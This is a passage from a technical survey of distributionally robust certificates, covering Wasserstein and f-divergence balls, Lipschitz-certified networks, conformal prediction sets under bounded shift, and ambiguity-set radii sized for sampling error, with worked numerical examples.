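Two other classifiers might also make 200 errors in 10,000 cases, but differ in how far the 3% of cases closest to becoming errors would have to move to be misclassified: an average of 0.01 units for one classifier and 1 unit for the other. The first would reach 5% error at a radius of 0.0003 and the second at 0.03, a hundredfold difference. Every f-divergence certificate would be the same for both.

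Measuring these distances is harder than counting errors. An attack that finds an error 0.1 units from a test case shows only that the nearest error is at most 0.1 units away. A certificate needs a lower bound on that distance, and failing to find a closer error doesn't provide one.

A classifier's scores alone don't show how far an input can move before the prediction changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the score margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, around one photograph from CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, ResNet-56, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within about 0.07 units of distance. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 keeps its prediction for at least 0.24 units around the same image.

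The tolerable radius also depends on the units of the inputs. If the only input is a length, switching from centimetres to millimetres multiplies every distance, and therefore the radius, by ten. This is harmless as long as the analyst converts the radius, but with several inputs conversion may be impossible.

Suppose the inputs are a patient's age and temperature, and the distance is the sum of the two changes. Each of the 3% of cases closest to the decision boundary can cross it with a change of 0.1 years or 0.15 degrees. The adversary changes the age, and the tolerable radius is 0.003. If age is recorded in months, the same change counts as 1.2 units, so the adversary changes the temperature instead and the tolerable radius becomes 0.0045. The classifier and the patients are the same, but the ball now contains different distributions.

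The analyst therefore has to decide how many years are equivalent to one degree before the radius means anything. The analyst also has to choose the cost of changing a label. An infinite cost excludes even small changes in how common each class is. It still allows shifts other than covariate shifts, because moving a case's input while keeping its label can change the distribution of outcomes given inputs. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless call their version a covariate-shift adversary.

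### A certificate from adversarial training

For a neural network, finding $\varphi_\gamma$ means searching for the worst nearby input, and the loss may have many local peaks. A search that stops at the wrong peak underestimates $\varphi_\gamma$, so the resulting bound may be too low. In 2017 Sinha and colleagues showed how to avoid this for small radii. They take $c$ to be squared distance and require the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient has a known Lipschitz constant. If $\gamma$ is large enough relative to that constant, the penalty for distance outweighs the curvature of the loss. The expression $\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ then has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

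The smoothness requirement rules out the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero and makes the search NP-hard, so the experiments use ELU, a smooth alternative. Training moves each example to its worst nearby version before updating the model, and takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The certificate is $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\varphi_\gamma$ over the training data, plus an allowance for sampling error. Its radii are not comparable with those above because the transport cost is squared. With the squared cost, the classifier in the running example would reach 5% error at a radius of about 0.0004 instead of 0.003.

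One small test used two-dimensional synthetic data and a network with hidden layers of four and two units, and another used MNIST digits. The certificate was almost tight near the radius achieved in training, but the plots left out the allowance for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use, because the allowance covers every model that training could have produced. On MNIST, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training data, so the guarantee was incomplete. At larger radii the method becomes a heuristic, and it did worse than other heuristics against large perturbations.

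### When networks grow

Wasserstein certificates also need a Lipschitz constant for the network or its gradient. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so people usually multiply the constants of its layers instead. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network never stretches the distance between two inputs that much.

In 2022, Weber and colleagues measured the effect by comparing their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, one by Sinha and colleagues and one by Cranko and colleagues based on the model's Lipschitz constant. They drew two classes from Gaussians in the plane and shifted every input by the same vector, so that they could convert the shift's length into either a Wasserstein or a Hellinger distance. All three certificates approached the true expected loss as the shift went to zero. As the networks became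 wider or deeper, both Wasserstein certificates loosened, while the Hellinger certificate barely changed because it uses only the mean and variance of the loss. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues also became vacuous quickly as the shift grew.

This is good evidence that bounds on a network's sensitivity get worse as the network grows, but weaker evidence that Hellinger balls are better than Wasserstein balls. The bell curves had a standard deviation of 1, so the original and shifted data overlapped heavily, and a shift of 0.1 had a Hellinger distance of about 0.035. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the same shift would still have a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, but its Hellinger distance would be almost 1 and the Hellinger certificate would give no useful bound.

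### Verified Lipschitz bounds in 2025 and 2026

Newer work avoids the loose product by designing networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Dividing a case's score margin by $\sqrt2$ then gives a certified distance within which the prediction can't change. Brau and colleagues point out that computing this distance takes only a single run of the model. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so it can apply to wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

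Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy $A(\varepsilon)$, the share of cases that the model gets right with a certified distance of at least $\varepsilon$. This figure also gives a Wasserstein certificate. Replace the 0-1 loss with one that is 1 on errors and falls steadily to 0 as the certified distance rises to $\varepsilon$. The new loss is never below the old one and has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\varepsilon$, so for every $Q$ in the ball

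$$E_Q[\text{error}]\le 1-A(\varepsilon)+\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the running example, 95% of cases are correct and at least 0.2 units from the boundary. If the certified distances matched the true ones, the bound at a radius of 0.003 would be $5\%+1.5\%=6.5\%$. This bound is looser than the exact 5%, but computing it requires only one published number.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled these designs to networks with one to two billion parameters, trained on ImageNet, where most earlier systems had at most 32 million. The layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, so the product of the layer constants is tight. Certified robust accuracy at a distance of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models, and accuracy kept improving with size. The loosening that Weber and colleagues saw is therefore avoidable, but only for networks designed this way from the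 start.

Transformers are still hard to certify because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their sensitivity has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A 5% error limit is also demanding by this field's standards, because the bound above can meet it only if $A(\varepsilon)$ exceeds 95%. The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack that Brau and colleagues report is 74%, without a certificate, from a model trained on 300 million generated images. Smaller perturbations would raise this accuracy but also increase $\rho/\varepsilon$.

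The software can also be wrong. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues used formal verification to find exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on many of them. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified distances too large.

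*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, from February 2026, is the most direct recent attempt to connect such constants to deployment error, but it is not reliable. It states that under covariate shift the expected loss rises by at most the radius times the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the predictor. The proof compares the losses at two inputs but uses the first input's label distribution for both.

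A predictor that always outputs 0 shows that the stated bound can fail under covariate shift. Suppose the correct label is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 above. If every input moves from 0.49 to 0.51 and the labelling rule stays fixed, the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. The predictor's Lipschitz constant is zero, so the bound allows no increase in loss, yet the error rate rises from 0 to 100%. The bound holds if each case keeps its label as it moves. For covariate shift, it needs another term for how quickly the label distribution changes with the input. The paper reports no experiments that could support the bound in practice.

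### One shift that suits each ball

Which kind of ball to use depends on the expected shift. The table compares their certificates for two shifts, with each ball's radius equal to the size of the shift. It uses the classifier from the running example, ignores sampling error and assumes that the even spacing near the boundary continues out to 2 units.

One shift raises the share of hard cases from 10% to 12%, while error rates stay at 1% on easy cases and 11% on hard ones. Easy and hard cases lie 10 units apart and have the same mix of labels. In the other shift, a recalibrated scanner moves every input by 0.002 units, to values that never occur under $P$.

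| Shift | Actual error | Chi-square certificate | Wasserstein certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hard cases | 2.2% | 2.9% | 26% |
| Recalibrated scanner | at most 2.03% | none at any radius | 4.4% |

Changing the mix produces a chi-square divergence of only 0.0044, but it moves 2% of the probability across 10 units, which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.2. An adversary allowed that distance could instead push almost a quarter of all cases over the decision boundary. The recalibration has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.002, but its chi-square divergence is infinite.

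Even where the Wasserstein ball does well, its certificate is more than twice the actual error, because the scanner moves every case by the same small amount, while the adversary can use the whole budget on the cases nearest the boundary. An analyst who knows that no case moves more than 0.002 units can certify a worst-case error of 2.03% directly. Lévy–Prokhorov sets relax the limit on movement by also letting a small share of cases move any distance.

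## Prediction sets that keep their coverage under bounded shift

The certificates so far bound a fixed classifier's error rate, so an owner who finds the worst-case rate too high has to retrain the model or leave it unused. If the model outputs a set of possible answers, the owner can instead enlarge the set to make it more likely to contain the right answer. The probability that it does is called the coverage. The owner can choose a coverage level and then enlarge the prediction sets until they keep that coverage under every shift in the ambiguity set.

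### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction builds prediction sets from almost any model, using a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when outcome $y$ looks wrong for input $x$. For classifiers, a common score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to $y$. A label given 70% probability scores 0.36, and one given 2% scores 3.9.

The owner takes $n$ labelled calibration cases held out from training, scores the true label of each one, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For each new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

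With 10,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 9,001st score. Suppose this score is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. If the model gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If ties are broken at random, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 10,001 scores, so it is among the lowest 9,001 with probability 9,001/10,001, just over 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model usually produces large sets.

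The 90% is an average over draws of the calibration sample. With samples of 10,000, the actual coverage varies from sample to sample around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The 90% is also an average over cases, so the sets could fail on every member of a group that makes up a tenth of $P$ and still have 90% coverage overall.

Exchangeability requires $Q=P$. If the new case comes from a different distribution, its score may tend to rank higher than the calibration scores, and coverage can then fall by any amount.

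### A higher quantile

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) keeps the procedure and raises the threshold. For a fixed threshold, let $\beta$ be the probability under $P$ that the true label's score is at or below it. Each case is either covered or not, so the two-coin argument used earlier for 0-1 loss applies. The lowest coverage $g_\rho(\beta)$ over an f-divergence ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ is the smallest $z$ for which a coin with heads probability $z$ has f-divergence at most $\rho$ from a coin with heads probability $\beta$.

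To keep $1-\alpha$ coverage over the whole ball, the owner needs the smallest $\beta$ for which $g_\rho(\beta)$ is at least $1-\alpha$, written $g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. The worst-case $(1-\alpha)$-quantile over the ball is therefore an ordinary quantile of the scores under $P$, at this higher level. The level depends only on $f$, the radius and the target coverage, although the model, the score and the number of labels affect how much the sets grow.

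For total variation, no event's probability can fall by more than $\rho$, so $g_\rho(\beta)=\beta-\rho$ when $\beta\ge\rho$. With a target of 90% and a radius of 0.05, the owner uses the 95% quantile. If the score at that quantile is 3.0, the probability cut-off falls from 10% to 5%, and the patient's third diagnosis joins the set.

For the chi-square divergence, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ and the limit on the coin divergence becomes

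$$\frac{(z-\beta)^2}{\beta}+\frac{(z-\beta)^2}{1-\beta}=\frac{(\beta-z)^2}{\beta(1-\beta)}\le\rho,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_\rho(\beta)=\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)},$$

again as long as this is not negative. Setting $g_\rho(\beta)=\tau$ and solving the quadratic for the larger root gives

$$g_\rho^{-1}(\tau)=\frac{\tau+\rho/2+\sqrt{\rho\,\tau(1-\tau)+\rho^2/4}}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\tau=0.9$ and $\rho=0.01$, this is $(0.9+0.005+0.0304)/1.01\approx0.926$, so the owner uses the 92.6% quantile. The closed form in Cauchois and colleagues has $2\rho$ under the square root in $g_\rho$. The factor of 2 is correct for the halved convention, $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$. Using that form with the unhalved divergence would give the 93.5% quantile, which is still valid but makes the sets larger than necessary.

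The table shows how much the choice of measure matters at the same numerical radius, ignoring sampling error.

| Measure, radius 0.01 | Lowest coverage with the 90% quantile | Quantile needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Chi-square | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| KL | 85.5% | 93.7% |
| Squared Hellinger | 80.0% | 96.8% |

With a finite calibration sample, the owner multiplies the level by $n+1$ and rounds up, as before. For 10,000 cases, this gives the 9,501st score for total variation at 0.05 and the 9,263rd for chi-square at 0.01.

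Each answer from the classifier with 200 errors is a prediction set with one label, and the 5% error limit means that these sets must have 95% coverage. To keep that coverage under any shift within a chi-square radius of 0.01, they need 96.8% coverage under $P$. They have at least 97.75% with 95% confidence, so the owner doesn't need larger sets. At a total variation radius of 0.05, the required level rises to 100%, because the adversary can move 5% of cases to arbitrarily high scores. Only sets that contain every label can then guarantee coverage.

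A small ball also gives little protection to small groups. If deployment consists entirely of a group that makes up a share $\delta$ of $P$, its chi-square divergence from $P$ is $1/\delta-1$. The divergence is 9 for a group that makes up a tenth of $P$, and a radius of 0.01 includes only groups that make up at least 99% of $P$.

### When the shift exceeds the radius

The owner may have picked too small a radius. Let $\rho^*$ be the true divergence of the deployment scores from the calibration scores, and suppose it is finite. If the calibration scores are independent draws from $P$ and the new case is independent of them, the theorem of Cauchois and colleagues states that

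$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the true outcome})\ \ge\ g_{\rho^*}\!\left(\frac{\lceil n\,g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\right).$$

By the rank argument, the fraction inside the brackets is a lower bound on the set's average coverage under $P$. For any calibration sample, the shift can reduce coverage from $\beta$ to $g_{\rho^*}(\beta)$ at worst. Because $g_{\rho^*}$ is convex, its average over calibration samples is at least its value at the average coverage.

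The assumed radius $\rho$ only sets the threshold, and the true divergence $\rho^*$ determines how much coverage the shift can remove. Because $g$ is continuous in the radius, the guarantee doesn't drop abruptly when $\rho^*$ passes $\rho$. Because $g$ is also convex in the radius, each equal increase in the shift lowers the guaranteed coverage by no more than the one before. The table ignores the small finite-sample correction.

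| True chi-square divergence | Guarantee, ordinary 90% quantile | Guarantee, threshold set for radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.01 | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.02 | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| 0.10 | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 66.5% |

If the shift is twice as large as planned, coverage falls by 1.1 percentage points. When shift is measured in total variation, coverage falls linearly, by one percentage point for each 0.01 by which the shift exceeds the radius.

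The theorem depends only on the divergence between score distributions, which can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions of inputs and labels. A recalibrated scanner or a slight change in every pixel can make the divergence between image distributions very large while hardly changing the scores. But computing a deployment case's score requires its true label, so the owner can't measure the score divergence from images alone.

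Cauchois and colleagues tested robust prediction sets with a fixed chi-square radius of 0.01 and a 95% coverage target on nine tabular datasets, reweighting the cases to create a shift. On five datasets, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target while the robust sets averaged more than 95% coverage, even though the reported divergences all exceeded the radius. Four of these divergences were between 0.02 and 0.05, and the fifth was 3.65, at which the theorem guarantees only 63% coverage. These shifts were evidently much milder than the worst case for their size. On the other four datasets, the divergences were larger than expected and the results were less consistent. The researchers also estimated a radius from validation data and tested it on images.

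The size of an input shift is a poor guide to how much coverage a particular model will lose. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same change over time during the COVID-19 pandemic but lost different amounts of coverage. Lee proposes using how heavily a model relies on its single most important feature as a warning sign, which can be measured without deployment data.

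Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, similarly object that total variation bounds subtract the same amount at every target level, even though a real shift may reduce coverage more at some levels than at others. A chi-square bound does vary with the level, subtracting 5 points from 50% coverage and 1 point from 99% at a radius of 0.01. But it follows the same formula for every shift, so it can't show which levels a particular shift affects. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the coverage loss using transport distances between calibration and test scores, and one of its two bounds needs only unlabelled test cases. Another refinement, in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), is to treat covariate and conditional shift separately.

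### Small moves for every case, large moves for a few

Real shifts often combine a slight change to every case with a large change to a few. A hospital might recalibrate its scanner and also start sending one patient in a thousand to a new machine. If the resulting images could not have occurred before, a chi-square ball can't include either change, and a total variation ball needs its maximum radius to include the recalibration alone, because recalibration changes every image.

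Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use an ambiguity set with a separate parameter for each kind of change. The local parameter $\varepsilon$ is the distance that every case may move. The global parameter $\rho$ is the share of cases that may change arbitrarily. A distribution $Q$ belongs to the set if some way of turning $P$ into $Q$ moves at most a share $\rho$ of the probability farther than $\varepsilon$:

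$$\inf_{\gamma}\ \gamma\big(\|Z-Z'\|>\varepsilon\big)\le\rho,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the joint distributions of a case $Z$ from $P$ and a case $Z'$ from $Q$. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is a total variation ball. With $\rho=0$, no case may move more than $\varepsilon$, which is a stricter condition than the Wasserstein limit on the average distance.

In the earlier example, the recalibration moved every input by 0.002 units, and a Wasserstein certificate bounded the error rate at 4.4%. A Lévy–Prokhorov set with $\varepsilon=0.002$ and $\rho=0.001$ covers both the recalibration and the new machine. If local moves keep each case's label, the bound is 2.13%, the sum of the earlier 2.03% for the recalibration and 0.1 points for the arbitrary changes, again ignoring sampling error.

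The next step converts a shift in high-dimensional data into a shift in scores. If the score has Lipschitz constant $k$, a case that moves by at most $\varepsilon$ changes its score by at most $k\varepsilon$. The share of cases that may change arbitrarily, $\rho$, stays the same. Every $Q$ in the original set therefore produces a score distribution in a one-dimensional Lévy–Prokhorov set with parameters $k\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. That set may also contain score distributions that no permitted change in the data could produce, which makes the result more cautious.

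In one dimension the adversary's best strategy is simple. It raises every score by $k\varepsilon$ and then moves a share $\rho$ of the cases from just below the threshold to above it. The worst-case quantile is

$$\text{the }(1-\alpha+\rho)\text{-quantile of the scores under }P,\ \text{plus }k\varepsilon .$$

The global parameter raises the quantile level, as in the total variation rule, and the local parameter raises the threshold itself. If $\rho$ reaches $\alpha$, the adversary can push the quantile as high as the scores go. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this rule and the f-divergence rule for robot planning.

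For the patient with four diagnoses, the 95% quantile was 3.0. With $k\varepsilon=0.5$, the threshold is 3.5 and the probability cut-off is 3%, so the set still contains three diagnoses. With $k\varepsilon=2$, the threshold is 5.0 and the cut-off falls to 0.7%, so the set also includes the fourth.

The rule requires the score to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Continuity on a compact domain does not guarantee one, although Aolaritei and colleagues remark that it does. For example, the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without bound near 0. The usual layers of image classifiers do give a finite constant.

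### Noise, corrupted labels and camera traps

Aolaritei and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs with artificial shifts. They added random noise between $-u$ and $u$ to every pixel channel of each test image and replaced a share $p$ of the test labels with a neighbouring label. They used the negative log probability as the score, aimed for 90% coverage, and repeated each test over 30 random splits into calibration and test data.

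They set $\rho=p$, which follows from the theory because a share $p$ of the labels may change arbitrarily. In theory, the local allowance should be $ku$, where $k$ is the score's Lipschitz constant for the chosen measure of pixel noise. Estimates of $k$ made the allowance too large to be useful, so they used $k=2$ throughout, which was enough to keep coverage in practice. The table shows how these choices affect the threshold.

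| Labels changed | Noise limit $u$ | Quantile level | Added to threshold | Probability cut-off multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 91% | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 92.5% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 1 | 95% | 2 | 0.14 |

Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shifts grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov sets stayed at or above 90% in all three settings. The theorem does not guarantee this experimental result, because it requires $k$ to bound how fast the score can change, and $k = 2$ was not such a bound.

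The chi-square method of Cauchois and colleagues also kept its coverage, with sets about the same size on ImageNet and considerably larger on MNIST. The comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of ball, because both methods report every label that scores below a threshold and differ only in where they put it. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, when the calibration scores are all distinct, a suitable radius reproduces the threshold that their procedure selects. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-square radius by hand for each setting and found coverage very sensitive to it, so the larger MNIST sets mean that the tuned radius was larger than necessary. The advantage of the Lévy–Prokhorov set here was that its parameters were obviously connected to the noise and the changed labels.

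The third dataset, iWildCam, contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with 182 possible classes, and its shift occurs naturally. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on images from the cameras used in training and tested on images from other locations, where the lighting, background and mix of animals differ. They had no obvious way to separate local from global changes, so they tried a grid of values, with $\varepsilon$ (here in units of the score) from 0 to 2 and $\rho$ from 0 to 0.02. For the pairs that gave exactly 90% coverage, the prediction sets contained about 7 classes on average.

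A high enough threshold covers any shift, so a large enough grid was certain to include a pair that worked. The informative result is that 90% coverage requires sets of 7 classes with this model and score, whichever ball the owner uses to justify the threshold. Finding the curve required the labels of the test images, which an owner would not have before deployment. Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work.

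## Radii sized for sampling error

The certificates so far took the radius as given. Many papers compute it from data, usually to account for the difference between a finite sample and the distribution $P$ that produced it. The analyst centres the ball on the sample and makes it just large enough to contain $P$ with a stated confidence. A radius chosen this way covers sampling error but not deployment shift, although the worst-case formulas are the same for both.

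### A ball that contains P

Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ observed cases. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, choose a radius $\varepsilon_n$ such that $P$ lies within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon_n$ of $\hat P_n$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. When it does, the worst-case expected loss over the ball of radius $\varepsilon_n$ around $\hat P_n$ is at least $E_P[\ell]$, so this worst case is an upper confidence bound on the expected loss under $P$.

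This bound holds for every decision at once, including one that an optimizer picked because it did well on this sample. Picking decisions that way makes their sample loss misleadingly low, a bias called the optimizer's curse. The owner of the running classifier doesn't face this bias, because the 10,000 test cases weren't used in training.

The radius comes from an inequality in Fournier and Guillin (2013), *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For data with $d$ dimensions, where $d\ne2$, and for $\varepsilon\le1$,

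$$\Pr\big(W(P,\hat P_n)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le c_1e^{-c_2n\varepsilon^{\max\{d,2\}}} .$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\beta$ and solving gives, for large enough $n$,

$$\varepsilon_n=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}} .$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails of $P$. The tails must be light enough that $E_P[e^{\|Z\|^a}]$ is finite for some $a>1$. Bounded data, such as pixel values, always meet this condition, but no finite sample can confirm it for data without a known bound.

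### The cost of dimension

In high dimensions the radius shrinks very slowly. The table leaves out the constants and starts from 10,000 cases.

| Dimensions $d$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | Cases needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 0.40 | about 10 million |
| 100 | 0.91 | about $10^{34}$ |

Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data. (Two dimensions are a borderline case with an extra logarithmic factor, which raises 0.01 to about 0.03 for uniform data on a square.)

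We can see where the rate comes from if we divide a $d$-dimensional cube into $n$ equal cells and draw $n$ cases uniformly from the cube. On average, about 37% of the cells stay empty. Turning the sample into the uniform distribution means moving probability into every empty cell, and much of it has to travel a distance comparable to the width of a cell, which is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. A better proof can't improve the rate, because the sample is that far from $P$. Some distributions are easier. Fournier and Guillin note that if $P$ has only two possible values, the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions.

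Even in two dimensions, a radius sized for sampling error can be too large for a classifier to pass certification. In the earlier Wasserstein example with evenly spaced cases, the worst-case error at radius $\rho$ was $0.02+\sqrt{0.3\rho}$. At a radius of 0.01 that is 7.5%, which fails the 5% requirement, while the ordinary binomial limit from the same test is 2.25%. This calculation gives changing a label the same transport cost as moving an input by one unit. An infinite cost for label changes would not work, because the class frequencies in a sample rarely match those of $P$ exactly, and any mismatch would exclude $P$ from the ball at every radius.

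Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn accept that their radius is too large in practice. The constants are loose, so the ball contains $P$ more often than required. The formula also depends on the sample only through its size. And the worst-case loss may exceed the true loss even when the ball does not contain $P$. They recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap, which redraws samples from the observed data.

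### A ball that misses P and still gives the right bound

*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows that a KL ball around a finite sample need not contain $P$ to bound one expected loss. This matters because the ball can never contain a continuous $P$.

Lam's ball consists of all reweightings of the sample whose divergence from equal weights is at most $\eta$. The divergence is KL with its arguments swapped:

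$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(n\omega_i)\le\eta .$$

The average losses that these reweightings can produce form an interval. The true expected loss lies in the interval exactly when the smallest divergence needed to reach it is at most $\eta$. By Art Owen's empirical likelihood theorem, $2n$ times this smallest divergence approaches a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom as the sample grows. Setting $\eta$ to the chi-square's 95% quantile divided by $2n$ therefore gives an interval with 95% confidence, even if the ball has no chance of containing $P$.

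There is one degree of freedom because the analyst is estimating one number. If the data can take $k$ values, a ball that contains $P$ must allow for errors in $k-1$ freely varying probabilities. Lam compared the two choices on a newsvendor problem with 30 simulated demands, repeated 1,000 times. With $k-1$ degrees of freedom, the intervals contained the true expected loss 99.6% of the time for $k=5$ and every time for $k=10$ or more, against a target of 95%. With one degree of freedom, coverage was close to 95% for every $k$ tested. For continuous demand, one degree of freedom gave coverage of 91.9% with 20 observations and about 94.5% with 50 or more.

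The same contrast appears in the running example. For the chi-square divergence, the ball that contains $P$ with 95% confidence has a radius equal to the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $n$. Here $k$ is the number of kinds of case the analyst distinguishes, with correct and incorrect answers counted as different kinds.

| Kinds of case $k$ | Radius that contains $P$ | Worst-case error |
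|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00038 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 6.6% |

The classifier fails when 1,000 kinds of case are distinguished, even though its test results are the same. The owner needs only an upper limit on the error rate, so the relevant number is the one-sided normal quantile, 1.645. The radius is $1.645^2/10{,}000\approx0.00027$, and the worst-case error is $0.02+\sqrt{0.00027\times0.0196}\approx2.2\%$. This is the usual one-sided 95% limit, written as a worst case over a ball.

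Lam's small radius works for a decision fixed in advance. If an optimizer searches over many decisions, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, so Lam replaces the chi-square quantile with one degree of freedom by a larger quantile, based on the maximum of many correlated chi-square variables. The radius still shrinks like $1/n$, as long as the family of losses is simple enough for a central limit theorem to hold over the whole family.

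### Wasserstein radii without the dimension problem

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, bring the same idea to Wasserstein balls. Their target is the best parameter $\theta_*$, the one that minimizes expected loss under $P$. For any $\theta$, they define

$$R_n(\theta)=\inf\{D(Q,\hat P_n): \theta\text{ minimizes expected loss under }Q\},$$

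where $D$ is a transport cost. This is the smallest radius at which some distribution in the ball makes $\theta$ the best choice. They set the radius to the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $R_n(\theta_*)$, so with that confidence the ball contains at least one distribution for which $\theta_*$ is best. That distribution need not be $P$.

Estimating a mean shows how much this can reduce the radius. Suppose the data have $d$ independent features, each with standard deviation 1. The smallest change that gives the sample the true mean is to shift every case by the same vector, whose length is typically about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 cases, that length is 0.03 for ten features and 0.1 for a hundred, compared with 0.40 and 0.91 in the table above. These distances are smaller because the shift only has to correct the sample's mean, not fill the gaps between cases.

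Blanchet, Kang and Murthy also prove that a standard form of penalized regression, the square-root LASSO, is the same problem as minimizing worst-case squared error over a transport ball. The penalty $\lambda$ is the square root of the radius, so a rule for the radius is also a rule for the penalty. Under regularity conditions they recommend

$$\lambda=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\,\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

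where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile function. At 95% confidence with 10,000 cases, this gives 0.077 for 10 variables and 0.096 for 100. In their experiments the rule performed about as well as cross-validation, without the repeated fitting.

Most of these results are asymptotic, meaning they hold as the sample grows while the dimension stays fixed. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a finite-sample version. If the radius is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability every model in a family has a true loss no greater than its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order $1/n$.

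In return, Gao assumes more about the loss. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, $P$ must have tails at least as light as those of a normal distribution, and every loss must have a bounded Lipschitz constant. The main version also requires each loss to approach its steepest slope far from the data. The 0-1 loss fails these conditions, so an analyst would have to replace it with a smoother one. The radius depends on the complexity of the model family instead of the data's dimension. In Gao's simplest bound, it grows like the square root of the ratio of parameters to cases, which is 10 for a million parameters and 10,000 cases. A sharper bound measures complexity near the best models and sometimes avoids any dependence on dimension.

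### Learned centres and radii

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, also changes the centre of the ball. The containment argument works for any centre, so a predictive model can supply it. A second model predicts how far that centre lies from the true distribution. Guo corrects this prediction by split conformal calibration over past tasks, each with its own distribution. The correction takes a high quantile of the amounts by which the predicted radius fell short on those tasks and adds it to the next prediction.

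The guarantee requires the past and new tasks to be exchangeable, and the analyst needs the true distances in past tasks or reliable upper bounds on them. Exchangeability plays the same role for tasks as $Q=P$ does for individual cases. On 25,000 simulated newsvendor tasks, the calibrated ball contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, against 91.1% for a bootstrap ball around the sample. But decisions based on the calibrated ball were worse, with an average excess cost of 1.22 compared with 0.68 for the bootstrap ball.

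Guo also tested a conditional model on tasks unlike those used for calibration, using a numerical approximation to the Wasserstein distance. Containment was 94.7% for familiar conditions, and 91.0% and 76.2% in two unseen ranges of the inputs. It was only 19.4% when the predictive model was deliberately wrong, so calibration on past tasks gave little protection against a new kind of error.

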